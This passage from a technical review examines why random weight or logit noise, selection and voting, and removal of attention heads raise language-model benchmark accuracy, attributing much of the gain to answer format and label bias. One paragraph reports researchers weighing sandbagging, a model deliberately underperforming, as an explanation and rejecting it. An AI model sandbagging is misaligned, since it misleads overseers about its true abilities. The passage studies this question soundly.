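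With $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ and $\text{tr}(H) = 100$, for example, the chance of improvement is 48% for $s = 0.001$, 40% for $s = 0.005$ and 16% for $s = 0.02$. The chance approaches one half as $s$ approaches zero. This is true of any smooth loss with a non-zero gradient, so it isn't surprising if nearly half of all small perturbations help with a task. But the typical improvement shrinks in proportion to $s$, so very small perturbations often help, but only slightly. If the weights are at a true minimum for the task, $g$ is zero and no small perturbation helps.

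These results concern loss, which changes smoothly, whereas accuracy changes in steps. A perturbation can lower the loss by making the model more confident about questions it already gets right, without correcting any answers. It can also raise accuracy while increasing the loss, if it narrowly corrects a few answers and makes the remaining errors worse.

### Random perturbations around pretrained models

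Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how often random perturbations help real models. They took Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and made 1,000 perturbed versions of each by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all the weights. Their prompts describe the task in words and contain no demonstrations, so these are not few-shot results.

They define the density of solutions as the probability that a perturbation raises the score by at least a margin $m$:

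$$\delta(m) = P\big[\text{score}(w+e) \ge \text{score}(w) + m\big].$$

This density grew steadily with model size. Across 500 perturbations per model, the share that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, which asks for an equation that makes a target number from given numbers, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

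The formula above predicts a rise towards 50% if curvature becomes less important relative to the gradient as models grow. That change alone would not take it past 50%. Gan and Isola describe the larger models as sitting in a valley of accuracy with higher points around them, which would correspond to negative total curvature for the task's loss. Exact ties also count towards the 64% and 60%, and accuracy need not follow the loss.

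Gan and Isola ranked 500 of the perturbations on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story. The perturbations were mostly specialists, and those that helped most with one task tended to harm others. Gan and Isola then subtracted the average correlation between the task rankings from 1. A result near 0 means that the same perturbations do well on every task, and a result near 1 means that success on one task does not predict success on another. The measure increased with model size, although sampling error in the accuracies also pushes it towards 1.

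Some specialisation follows from the geometry of the task gradients alone. For small noise, the correlation between the loss changes on two tasks is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If pretraining had reached a minimum of the average loss on two tasks, their gradients would be opposite, and every small perturbation that helped one would harm the other. With seven tasks and gradients of equal length, the average correlation would be −1/6. The benchmarks are a tiny part of what pretraining covers, so their gradients don't have to cancel. Still, the example shows why an improvement on one task is not a sign of a better model overall.

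Gan and Isola turned the perturbations into a practical method called RandOpt. They generated 5,000 perturbations with slightly less noise, scored each on 200 examples, kept the best 50, and took a majority vote of their answers. With RandOpt, accuracy on Countdown rose from 10.0% to 58.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 10.8% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Much of the gain can come from the format of the answers. Gan and Isola broke down the results of the 3-billion-parameter model on 1,319 GSM8K questions, using a checker that rejected answers in the wrong format. RandOpt scored 86.7%. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but was marked wrong because of its format. On another 12.3%, the original model's answer had been wrong and RandOpt's vote was right. On only 0.7% did the vote turn a right answer into a wrong one. Format therefore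 accounted for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers.

Gan and Isola also considered sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. Noise might disturb whatever holds such a model back. They think this explanation is unlikely, mainly because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and show no sign of deliberate sandbagging. That argument rules out an intentional handicap, but not an accidental one such as a poor answer format.

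### How much comes from selection and voting

A single perturbed model gains much less than the vote does. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) ran RandOpt with 1,000 perturbations on small Qwen2.5 models. They tested both the best single perturbation and a vote among the best 20, averaging the results over five runs.

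| Task and model size | Intact | Best single perturbation | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 0.35% | 6.81% | 10.46% |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.20% | 14.60% | 36.02% |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.54% | 18.89% | 50.12% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.80% | 43.99% | 47.13% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.49% | 66.13% | 72.40% |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.00% | 39.80% | 53.60% |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best single perturbation raised the score on the selection examples from 58.0% to 63.3%, but it did slightly worse than the intact model on the test, so the gain was apparently luck. Cendra and colleagues also tried a search that used earlier scores to choose the next perturbation. In one GSM8K run with 200 candidates, the top candidates' selection scores rose from about 80% to 88%, while their test accuracy stayed at about 68%. A better search can therefore overfit the selection examples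 more. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař also got mixed results on Countdown, depending on the rule for selecting perturbations.

Removing a head is more like the single perturbation than the vote. These results suggest that a single random change to the weights can sometimes help, but that the gains are modest and uneven.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the vote's large gains and then tested whether those gains depend on the weights at all. With noise in every weight of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, selection and voting raised its Countdown accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Their first test confined the noise to small parts of the model. Noise in any one layer recovered much of the gain. Even noise in only the first layer's query or key matrices, which affects where that layer's heads attend, recovered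 85–89% of it. If noise almost anywhere produces the benefit, improving a model by disturbing one place does not show that anything was wrong there.

They then left the weights unchanged and added a random vector to the logits. Each copy of the model had its own vector, the same for every token and question, so a copy might always be more likely to produce "therefore" and less likely to produce "but". Selection and voting worked as before. The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 answers in each vote.

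| Task | Intact | Logit noise and vote | Ordinary sampling and vote | Weight noise and vote | Average of perturbed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 36.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 66.1% |
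| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 31.9% |

Logit noise did about as well with 1,000 candidates as weight noise did with 5,000. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 candidates, they found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three.

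Averaging the weights of the perturbed copies into a single model gained little. Averaging 50 independent perturbations reduces the noise by a factor of about seven, but would preserve a useful change shared by the selected copies. The small gain suggests that the copies had little in common, and that the vote worked by combining different answers.

In ordinary sampling, the model answers each question 50 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This method uses neither perturbations nor selection. On Countdown with the same OLMo model, Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for it, well below RandOpt, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.1%. If the higher figure is right, voting over varied answers explains nearly all of the gain on this task. Selection matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong.

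Small weight changes have much the same effect as changes to the logits. On Countdown, Dufour and colleagues estimated the logit changes from the first-order term alone. At their usual noise level, this estimate reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise had changed the model's top choice of token, but it became much less accurate with more noise. They claim that the gains can occur without anything useful near the pretrained weights, but they don't rule out that something useful is there. Their language experiments only used models with up to 7 billion parameters.

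### Toy models

Gan and Isola also reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicts the next value of a curve. They made 1,000 perturbed versions and tested them on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the perturbed versions came close to the line. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the network often continued the line wrongly, but some of its perturbed versions did well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and perturbing it did not help. In the earlier derivation's terms, this network was at a minimum for the test task, so $g$ was about zero.

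In *When does RandOpt work?*, Liu used only sine waves. He trained a network to predict one step ahead on short sequences, then adapted it to generate longer ones. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, did better on short sequences, while random perturbations did better on long ones. At a length of 5, the error was 0.563 before adaptation, 0.234 with Adam and 0.081 with RandOpt. Liu warns that the results are sensitive to the random seed and that he did not tune the methods systematically. Still, random perturbations helped a network that had seen only one type of curve, so a varied training mixture may not be essential. It may be enough that the weights don't minimise the loss on the new task.

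### Noise on a biased model

Random noise can also raise accuracy without any voting or selection. For example, a model might classify film reviews, half of which are positive. Suppose its margin in favour of "positive" is +3 for every positive review and +0.5 for every negative one. It then calls every review positive and is right 50% of the time. The model distinguishes the two kinds of review, but its constant preference for "positive" keeps that difference from changing its answers.

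Now add standard normal noise to the margin, drawn afresh for each review. A positive review stays on the right side of zero with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%. A negative review moves to the right side with probability $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 30.9%. Expected accuracy is

$$\frac{\Phi(3) + \Phi(-0.5)}{2} \approx 65.4\%.$$

The noise contains no information about the reviews. It raises accuracy because the wrong answers have margins close to zero and the right ones have margins far from it. The average loss on the right label still rises, from about 0.51 to 0.58. Accuracy peaks at about 67% when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6, then falls back towards 50% as the noise grows. An experimenter could easily mistake this peak for the best strength of a regulariser. Subtracting 1.75 from every margin would bring accuracy to 100%.

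The same reasoning gives a general condition. With two labels, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the margin reverses an answer with probability $\Phi(-|M_i|/\sigma)$, whether the answer was right or wrong. The expected gain in accuracy over $n$ questions is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|M_i|}{\sigma}\right) - \sum_{i\ \text{right}} \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|M_i|}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

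If the model is right at least half of the time at every size of margin, such noise can't raise its expected accuracy. A real gain therefore means that the model is usually wrong in some range of margins, and an obvious possible cause is a strong preference for one label. This condition applies strictly only to noise on the margin itself, because noise inside a network may also shift the margin systematically through later nonlinear components.

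Fixed noise combined with selection works even better. Suppose each copy of the biased model gets one random shift, which it applies to every review. About 31% of the copies get a shift between −3 and −0.5 and become perfect, while the others stay at 50%. With ten copies, there is a 97% chance that at least one is perfect, and that copy will stay perfect on held-out reviews. The experimenter would have found a real improvement by random search, but it only cancels the model's preference for one label.

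Dufour and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers. On Waterbirds, a two-class benchmark, adding selected random biases to the class scores raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by 5.0 points, from 78.9%. A single calculated correction to the decision threshold raised it by the same amount. Adding noise to the image model's weights and refitting the classifier raised it by only 0.3 points. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, where the training and test images came from similar distributions, none of these methods helped much.

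Selection can also strengthen a preference when that preference raises the score. On the chemistry task, with 1,000 candidates each, logit noise scored 42.7% and weight noise 39.4%. Logit noise scored higher by choosing the most common reaction class more often. When each class counted equally, its accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 29.7% for weight noise.

A few-shot gain from adding noise or removing random heads therefore doesn't show that regularisation occurred, in any sense of the term. For instance, Cho and colleagues obtained a four-point gain by removing random heads from one Llama 3 model, but the model might have had a bias towards certain labels that almost any disturbance would weaken.

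### Random vectors in the prompt

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests another kind of inference noise, which it calls random soft prompts. These are sequences of random vectors that the experimenter inserts before or after the token embeddings of the prompt. The vectors have the same overall mean and variance as real embeddings but correspond to no words. They affect every head that attends to them. If a head puts a share $p$ of its attention on the random vectors, its output becomes

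$$o = (1-p)\,\tilde{o} + \eta,$$

where $\tilde{o}$ is the average over the real tokens, using the head's attention weights rescaled to sum to 1, and $\eta$ is what the random vectors contribute. The head's normal output shrinks and noise takes its place, so this intervention combines shrinking with added noise. With $r$ random vectors and $n$ real tokens, the share is

$$p = \frac{r}{r + n e^{c}},$$

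where $c$ measures how much better real tokens match the head's query than random vectors do. With $c = 0$ and ten random vectors, $p$ is 9% after 100 real tokens and 1% after 1,000. The disturbance is therefore strongest at the start of an answer and fades as the answer gets longer.

The largest gains came from base models given questions in a chat format they had not been fine-tuned on. Random vectors at the start raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 34.4% to 61.6% on MATH-500 and from 37.5% to 66.1% on GSM8K. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the effect on GSM8K depended on the vectors' position. Accuracy was 58.3% without them, 56.3% with them at the start and 75.9% with them at the end.

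Models with a suitable format often gained little from random vectors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 95.5% on GSM8K without them and 95.6% with them at the end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 85.8% to 76.3% with them at the start. *From Noise to Diversity* attributes the benefits to more varied first tokens, which can lead the model to reason differently. This fits the pattern of gains, because the wrong format can lead a model into a bad opening, and a different opening can then help a lot. But such a gain is weak evidence that noise helps a model that is already working normally.

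### Training noise that weakens a shortcut

Regularisation in the strict sense can itself remove a shortcut. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, trained image classifiers mostly on clean pictures, but used noisy ones at regular intervals, typically for one in every five passes through the data. They report that this improved accuracy on clean images, corrupted images and images in unfamiliar styles, in both convolutional networks, which build on local detail, and a vision transformer, which uses attention.

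For normally distributed noise on the input, Wiemann and colleagues derive the same curvature term as above, with curvature now taken with respect to the pixels. Impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, also has a first-order effect. It moves a pixel of brightness $x$ towards $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on average, so it adds a term proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tfrac{1}{2}-x)^\top \nabla_x L\big],$$

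which makes it costly for the network to be very sensitive to high-contrast pixels. From maps of which parts of an image influenced the classifiers, they conclude that impulse noise reduced the convolutional networks' reliance on local detail, while normal noise made the transformer less likely to use large-scale spurious features, meaning patterns that go along with the right label in training without being part of what defines it.

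In these experiments the noise regularised the networks by making a shortcut less useful during training, so the optimiser found weights that relied on it less. Regularisation and shortcut removal are therefore compatible explanations of the result. The evidence comes from image classifiers and depends partly on interpreting the maps, but the argument is not specific to images. Switching off a head in a trained language model might also remove a shortcut, but the remaining weights would not change, because there would be no further training in which the model could learn a better rule.

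## Heads that favour one label regardless of the input

Noise can help a model that labels almost every review positive, because it weakens that bias. If a single head causes much of the bias, removing that head should have the same effect and do less damage than noise.

### Where label bias comes from

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of label bias by source. Vanilla label bias is a preference for the label word itself, perhaps because the word is common in the pretraining text. Context-label bias comes from the rest of the prompt, including the template and the choice and order of the demonstrations. For example, a model may favour "negative" because most of the demonstrations are negative. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the inputs. Ordinary words in medical notes tend to be associated with illness,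 so a model choosing between "sick" and "healthy" may favour "sick" regardless of the note's content.

Fei and colleagues measured domain-label bias in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The task was to label tweets as "hate" or "neutral", and the two classes were about equally common. When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model had no preference between the labels. When they used random words from the tweets themselves, its average probabilities were 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". They define the amount of domain-label bias as

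$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\big|P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random words from the task})\big|,$$

which is about 0.45 in this case. On the datasets where this number was large, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing.

An attention head could produce any of these biases. If it attends mainly to fixed words in the template, its output is nearly the same for every input, so it shifts the margin by nearly the same amount each time. If it attends to the demonstrations, the shift may be the same for every input but change when the demonstrations change. A head that responds to words typical of the domain may consistently favour one label on one dataset but not on another.

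Label bias can also come from the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and only the weights depend on the text. Zhou and colleagues added up the scores that these vectors give to label words in Llama-2-7B. "Positive" got a higher total than "negative", and without demonstrations the model also predicted "positive" more often on SST-2. The gap was larger between "good" and "bad", while "disappointed" got a higher total than "satisfied". In both cases, the model's predictions changed accordingly.

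### How a constant push moves the threshold

Suppose that, without a certain head, the margins in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average +1.2 for positive reviews and −1.2 for negative reviews. The model then classifies $\Phi(1.2)$, or 88.5%, of the reviews in each class correctly.

Now the head adds 0.8 to every margin, so the averages become +2.0 and −0.4. The model gets 97.7% of positive reviews right but only 65.5% of negative ones. If half of the reviews are positive, its accuracy is 81.6%, and removing the head raises it by 7 points.

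Removing the head doesn't make the model better at telling the classes apart. With or without it, the average margins of the two classes differ by 2.4, and a random positive review has a higher margin than a random negative one in 95.5% of pairs. The head has the same effect as lowering the threshold for answering "positive" from 0 to −0.8.

Whether that is a bad threshold depends on how common each class is. If 90% of the reviews are positive, accuracy is 94.5% with the head and 88.5% without it, so the same removal now loses 6 points. When a share $\pi$ of the inputs is positive, the average margins are $\pm m$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the best constant to add to every margin is

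$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2m}\,\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

When 90% of the reviews are positive, this is 0.92, so the head's push of 0.8 is close to ideal. Removing the head helps only if fewer than about 71% of the reviews are positive. Removal may therefore raise accuracy on a balanced benchmark but lower it in an application where one label is much more common.

Many components can have constant pushes at once, and the answers depend on their total, $B$. On balanced data, accuracy is

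$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+B}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-B}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

which falls towards 50% as $B$ moves away from zero in either direction. Leaving aside how later components react, removing a head with push $b$ changes the total to $B-b$. This helps only if $b$ has the same sign as $B$ and is less than twice as large.

So a strongly biased head can be useful. If one head adds 0.8 and another subtracts 0.8, the intact model has 88.5% accuracy, and removing either head lowers it to 81.6%. It is also possible that a head whose removal helps is not the main cause of the bias. If the MLPs push towards "positive", removing any head that pushes the same way will offset some of their effect.

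### Correcting the final scores

Calibration corrects the final label scores for label bias without touching the inside of the model. The usual method is to estimate the average probability $\bar P(y)$ that the model gives each label on inputs without real content, and then divide by it:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y\mid x)}{\bar P(y)} = \arg\max_y\big[\text{logit}(y) - \log \bar P(y)\big].$$

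The two forms agree because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every label. With two labels, calibration subtracts a constant from every margin. In the tweet example, it subtracts $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, from the margin in favour of "hate". In the worked example above, the right constant would recover the full 7 points with the head still in place.

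Calibration methods differ mainly in how they estimate $\bar P$. Contextual calibration replaces the input with a placeholder such as "N/A". Fei and colleagues found that the placeholder can be biased, and that using "N/A" on sentiment tasks made GPT-J lean towards "positive". Their method, domain-context calibration, makes 20 texts from random words in the dataset, each as long as an average input, and averages the probabilities over them.

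They compared the methods on three sets of tweets with strong domain-label bias, using eight demonstrations. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives every class equal weight. GPT-J averaged 50.8 without calibration, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the scores were 47.4, 49.8 and 61.8. Increasing the number of demonstrations to 16 made little difference to the uncalibrated models' scores.

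These scores show only indirectly how much bias was present. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured it more directly in ten open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. One of their measures compares the accuracy on each class, $\text{acc}_i$, with the overall accuracy, $\text{acc}$:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}(\text{acc}_i-\text{acc})^2},$$

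where $c$ is the number of classes. In the worked example with balanced classes, this is 0.20 with the head and 0 without it. The Llama-2 models averaged at least 0.6 with no more than two demonstrations and about 0.4 with eight. For two balanced classes and an overall accuracy of 70%, a value of 0.4 means that the model gets 98% of one class right and 42% of the other.

Their second measure is the distance between the model's average label probabilities and equal probabilities. This distance can be small even when RSD is high. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every input, its average probabilities are 0.05 from equal. But it always answers "yes", so on balanced data its RSD is 1, the highest possible value for two classes.

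Reif and Schwartz found that calibration doesn't always reduce bias. Contextual calibration made the instruction-tuned models less accurate and more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few demonstrations, but mostly failed to improve instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, estimates the bias from the model's predictions on the demonstrations. It gave the best accuracy of the three methods, and with 8 or 16 demonstrations it also gave the least bias. If calibration fails to improve accuracy, the constant may be wrong, and the model may still have label bias.

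### Components that always give the same label

Chang and colleagues looked for label bias in individual components, again treating each one as a small classifier. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-Instruct-7B (all 2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). For each of eight tasks they tried 15 prompts, combining five sets of three or four demonstrations with three templates. Labels were balanced in both the demonstrations and the 2,000 test examples per task, so a constant preference for one label gave no advantage.

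A component is label-biased if it predicts the same label for the entire test set. On average, 29.1% of components were label-biased in Llama-2-7B, 26.4% in Llama-2-13B, 22.8% in Mistral-Instruct-7B and 29.7% in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B, the share ranged from 11.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options, to 44.2% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

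About 300 of Llama-2-7B's 1,056 components are thus label-biased on an average task, but the count doesn't measure how much harm they do. A component that always adds 0.01 to the margin counts as much as one that always adds 1. Pushes in opposite directions also cancel, and some components may correct for the bias of others.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the demonstrations cause these preferences. In two-label tasks, they took the component that most strongly favoured each label and tested it on prompts whose four demonstrations all had the same label. Each component still predicted the label it favoured for every test example, even when all the demonstrations had the other label. At least in these extreme cases, the preference seems to come from the label words or the template, not from the demonstrations' labels.

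If components that favour one label regardless of the input make the model's combined output less accurate, a single component without that bias might outperform the full model. The best component of Llama-2-7B averaged 66.6% over the eight tasks, 5.4 points above the full model's 61.2%. The best components of Llama-2-13B, Mistral-Instruct-7B and Llama-3-8B outperformed their full models by 4.5, 1.7 and 0.7 points.

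Choosing the components on the test set inflates these leads. With 2,000 examples and over 1,000 components, the inflation could reach about 3.4 points if all the components were equally good and had independent errors. This inflation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead in the two Llama-2 models, but it could explain the smaller leads in the other two.

Results on other datasets avoid this problem. Chang and colleagues took the component that did best on one dataset and tested it on a related one, with these accuracies:

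| Model | Yelp reviews: full model | Yelp reviews: component | MedNLI: full model | MedNLI: component | BoolQ contrast set: full model | BoolQ contrast set: component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.7% | 94.9% | 34.3% | 42.6% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 95.9% | 96.0% | 46.8% | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 97.0% | 95.6% | 57.3% | 61.9% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.8% | 95.9% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 77.3% | 73.9% |

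They used SST-2 to choose the components for Yelp, MNLI for MedNLI (medical inference) and BoolQ for its contrast set of slightly edited questions. The single component beat the full model in seven of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by 8 to 10 points. In those seven, the other components made the answers worse on balance. Label bias would explain this, but so would noise or components that favour the wrong answers.

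A change in the total push could also explain why small edits to a template, such as the extra space for SST-2, can greatly alter accuracy while most components behave much as before. When Chang and colleagues replaced a line break with a space in an AGNews template, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 43.9% to 88.5%, although the component accuracies in the two versions had a correlation of 0.82. The pattern was weaker on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing the labels from "no" and "yes" to "No" and "Yes" raised accuracy from 54.3% to 68.7%, but the component accuracies had a correlation of only 0.23.

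In Pythia-6.9B, the best component for AGNews reached good accuracy early in pretraining and stayed there, while the full model's accuracy fluctuated and varied widely between prompts. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model has the ability to do the task before its answers show it.

Some errors have a cause other than a constant push towards one label. Chang and colleagues gave Mistral-Instruct-7B stories with two possible middle sentences. The model was right 76.8% of the time when asked for the more sensible sentence, but only 40.6% when asked for the less sensible one. In the simple model above, a constant push can't take balanced two-label accuracy below 50%, so the second result suggests that many margins had the wrong sign for another reason. The component that did worst on the first task scored 58.7% on the second, so the model seems to have kept choosing the sensible sentence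 despite the instruction.

### Reweighting compared with calibration

Chang and colleagues also tested how much a model gains when they correct its components individually. From 24 labelled examples, they used three or four as demonstrations. With the rest they learned the weights $w_j$ on the components' direct contributions by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} -\log P_w(y\mid x) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

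where $P_w$ gives the label probabilities after reweighting. The second term pushes the weights towards zero, so unhelpful components tend to lose influence.

They compared this with a form of calibration that learns one multiplier $v_y$ for each label from the same examples and multiplies that label's final probability by it. If the multipliers are positive, this adds $\log v_y$ to each label's score. This calibration can move the thresholds between labels but can't change how individual components respond to an input.

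The accuracies below are averages over the eight tasks. The last column is a calculation from the others.

| Model | Uncorrected | Calibration | Reweighting | Calibration's gain as a share of reweighting's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 75% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 84% |

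With 12 labelled examples, moving a few thresholds gives 69% to 83% of the improvement from adjusting over a thousand components. If removing a head raises accuracy by a few points on tasks like these, a shift in the threshold could well be the cause.

These shares don't mean that label bias causes three quarters of the errors that reweighting corrects. Both methods learn from about 20 examples, which is enough to estimate calibration's few multipliers fairly well but leaves a lot of uncertainty about reweighting's thousand weights, so reweighting's advantage might grow with more examples. Reweighting can also imitate calibration by changing the weights of label-biased components, so the two gains overlap, and their sizes don't show by how much.

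The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On AGNews, calibration raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 70.0% to 78.4%, while reweighting raised it to 88.1%. This one task accounts for nearly three fifths of reweighting's total lead over calibration in that model. On QQP, calibration did better than reweighting, with 73.4% against 71.9%. Reweighting's overall lead was statistically significant in all four models, but the test treated 120 results per model as independent when many shared the same demonstrations.

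### UniBias

UniBias, the method of Zhou and colleagues, removes biased components while the model runs. It identifies them from their direct contributions to the label scores at the last token of the prompt. Let $a_y^{(k)}$ be a head's contribution to the score of label $y$ on sample $k$, with mean $\bar a_y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_y$ over the samples. A head counts as biased if it meets three criteria.

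- It is related to the labels: its contributions to all the label scores add up to more than a threshold, $\sum_y \bar a_y > t_1$.
- It favours some labels over others: its contributions $a_y^{(k)}$ differ from their mean over the labels, $\mu^{(k)}$, by more than $t_2$ on average.
- It hardly responds to the input: its contributions vary little between samples, relative to their size.

For $c$ labels and $p$ samples, the second criterion is

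$$\frac{1}{pc}\sum_{k}\sum_y \big|a_y^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}\big| > t_2.$$

The absolute value is an assumption. The formula that Zhou and colleagues print leaves it out and is therefore always zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. For the third criterion they average $\sigma_y/\bar a_y$ over the labels, weighted by each label's share of the total mean, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\sum_y \sigma_y}{\sum_y \bar a_y} < t_3.$$

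A head that adds 1.5 to "positive" and 0.7 to "negative" on average, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a total of 2.2, an average deviation of 0.4 and a relative variation of 0.09. It adds 0.8 to the average margin, like the head in the worked example. But a head that adds nothing to "positive" and subtracts 0.8 from "negative" has the same effect on the margin, and it fails the first criterion whenever $t_1$ is positive. The method can therefore miss heads that favour one label by suppressing the other.

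Zhou and colleagues apply similar criteria to the fixed vectors in the MLPs. They choose the thresholds by trying many combinations on 20 labelled examples per class and keeping the one that makes the average label scores most equal. They use the labels only to get the same number of examples from each class, and about twice as many unlabelled examples worked as well.

This search largely avoids the inflation from picking the best of many heads, because it doesn't look for the highest accuracy. But it assumes that equal average scores are desirable. If 90% of the reviews were positive, it would still favour removing the head in the worked example, which would lower accuracy by 6 points.

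The main experiments covered 12 datasets, with one demonstration per class and five different draws of demonstrations. UniBias raised the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 67.07% to 70.46%, and that of Llama-2-13B from 72.54% to 75.51%. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 94.5% on SST-2 and from 72.9% to 80.8% on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they need, but it rose by only 1.1 points on MNLI.

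UniBias also made accuracy more stable. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy across draws of demonstrations fell from 6.0 to 0.6 points. When Zhou and colleagues varied the choice of demonstrations, their order or the template, the intact model's accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points, and UniBias reduced this to less than 4. One would expect this if different prompts mainly move the threshold.

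Removing only heads raised average accuracy on Llama-2-7B by 2.6 points to 69.7%, while removing only MLP vectors raised it by 1.3 points, so the heads account for most of the effect. About two thirds of the total gain from removing heads came from SST-2, TREC and SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment. On MNLI, removing heads lowered accuracy by a point.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed the same eight heads on every task, picking heads that UniBias had often identified as biased. Average accuracy on six datasets rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% when they used UniBias to choose components separately for each task. Accuracy improved on all six datasets, although the researchers may have used some of them to choose the heads.

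These tasks used different label words, including "positive" and "negative", "yes" and "no", and the letters A to D, so a fixed preference for one word could hardly help explain the gains on all of them. Some of the eight heads may instead favour a position in the prompt, as one head favours the last demonstration.

### What the UniBias comparison leaves out

Zhou and colleagues compared UniBias with three calibration methods on the same datasets. For Llama-2-7B, the best of the three was domain-context calibration, which averaged 68.70% accuracy, a gain about half as large as UniBias's. For Llama-2-13B, the best was contextual calibration, which gained 0.5 points, compared with 3.0 for UniBias.

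This comparison is only limited evidence that removing biased components does more than move a threshold, because both of these methods estimate the bias from inputs without real content, while UniBias uses 20 real examples per class. A fairer comparison would use the same examples to estimate one constant per label and subtract it from the final scores. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that calibration based on real examples can be much more effective.

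There was also no comparison with random heads, which matters because Cho and colleagues found earlier that removing random heads can sometimes raise accuracy too. Such a comparison should use several random sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows how much random sets can differ, although the study concerns social stereotypes, a different kind of bias. The intact Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct made a stereotyped choice in 76% of its classifiable answers. When random sets of heads from the same layers were removed, the figure ranged from 64% to 100% across nine usable sets. A researcher who tested only one of these sets could have concluded that random removal reduces bias or that it makes bias much worse.

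The criteria are based on direct contributions, but the method removes heads during the run, so later components can change their outputs in response. Comparing the predicted and actual shifts in the average margin would help show how much this matters.

### Results on newer models

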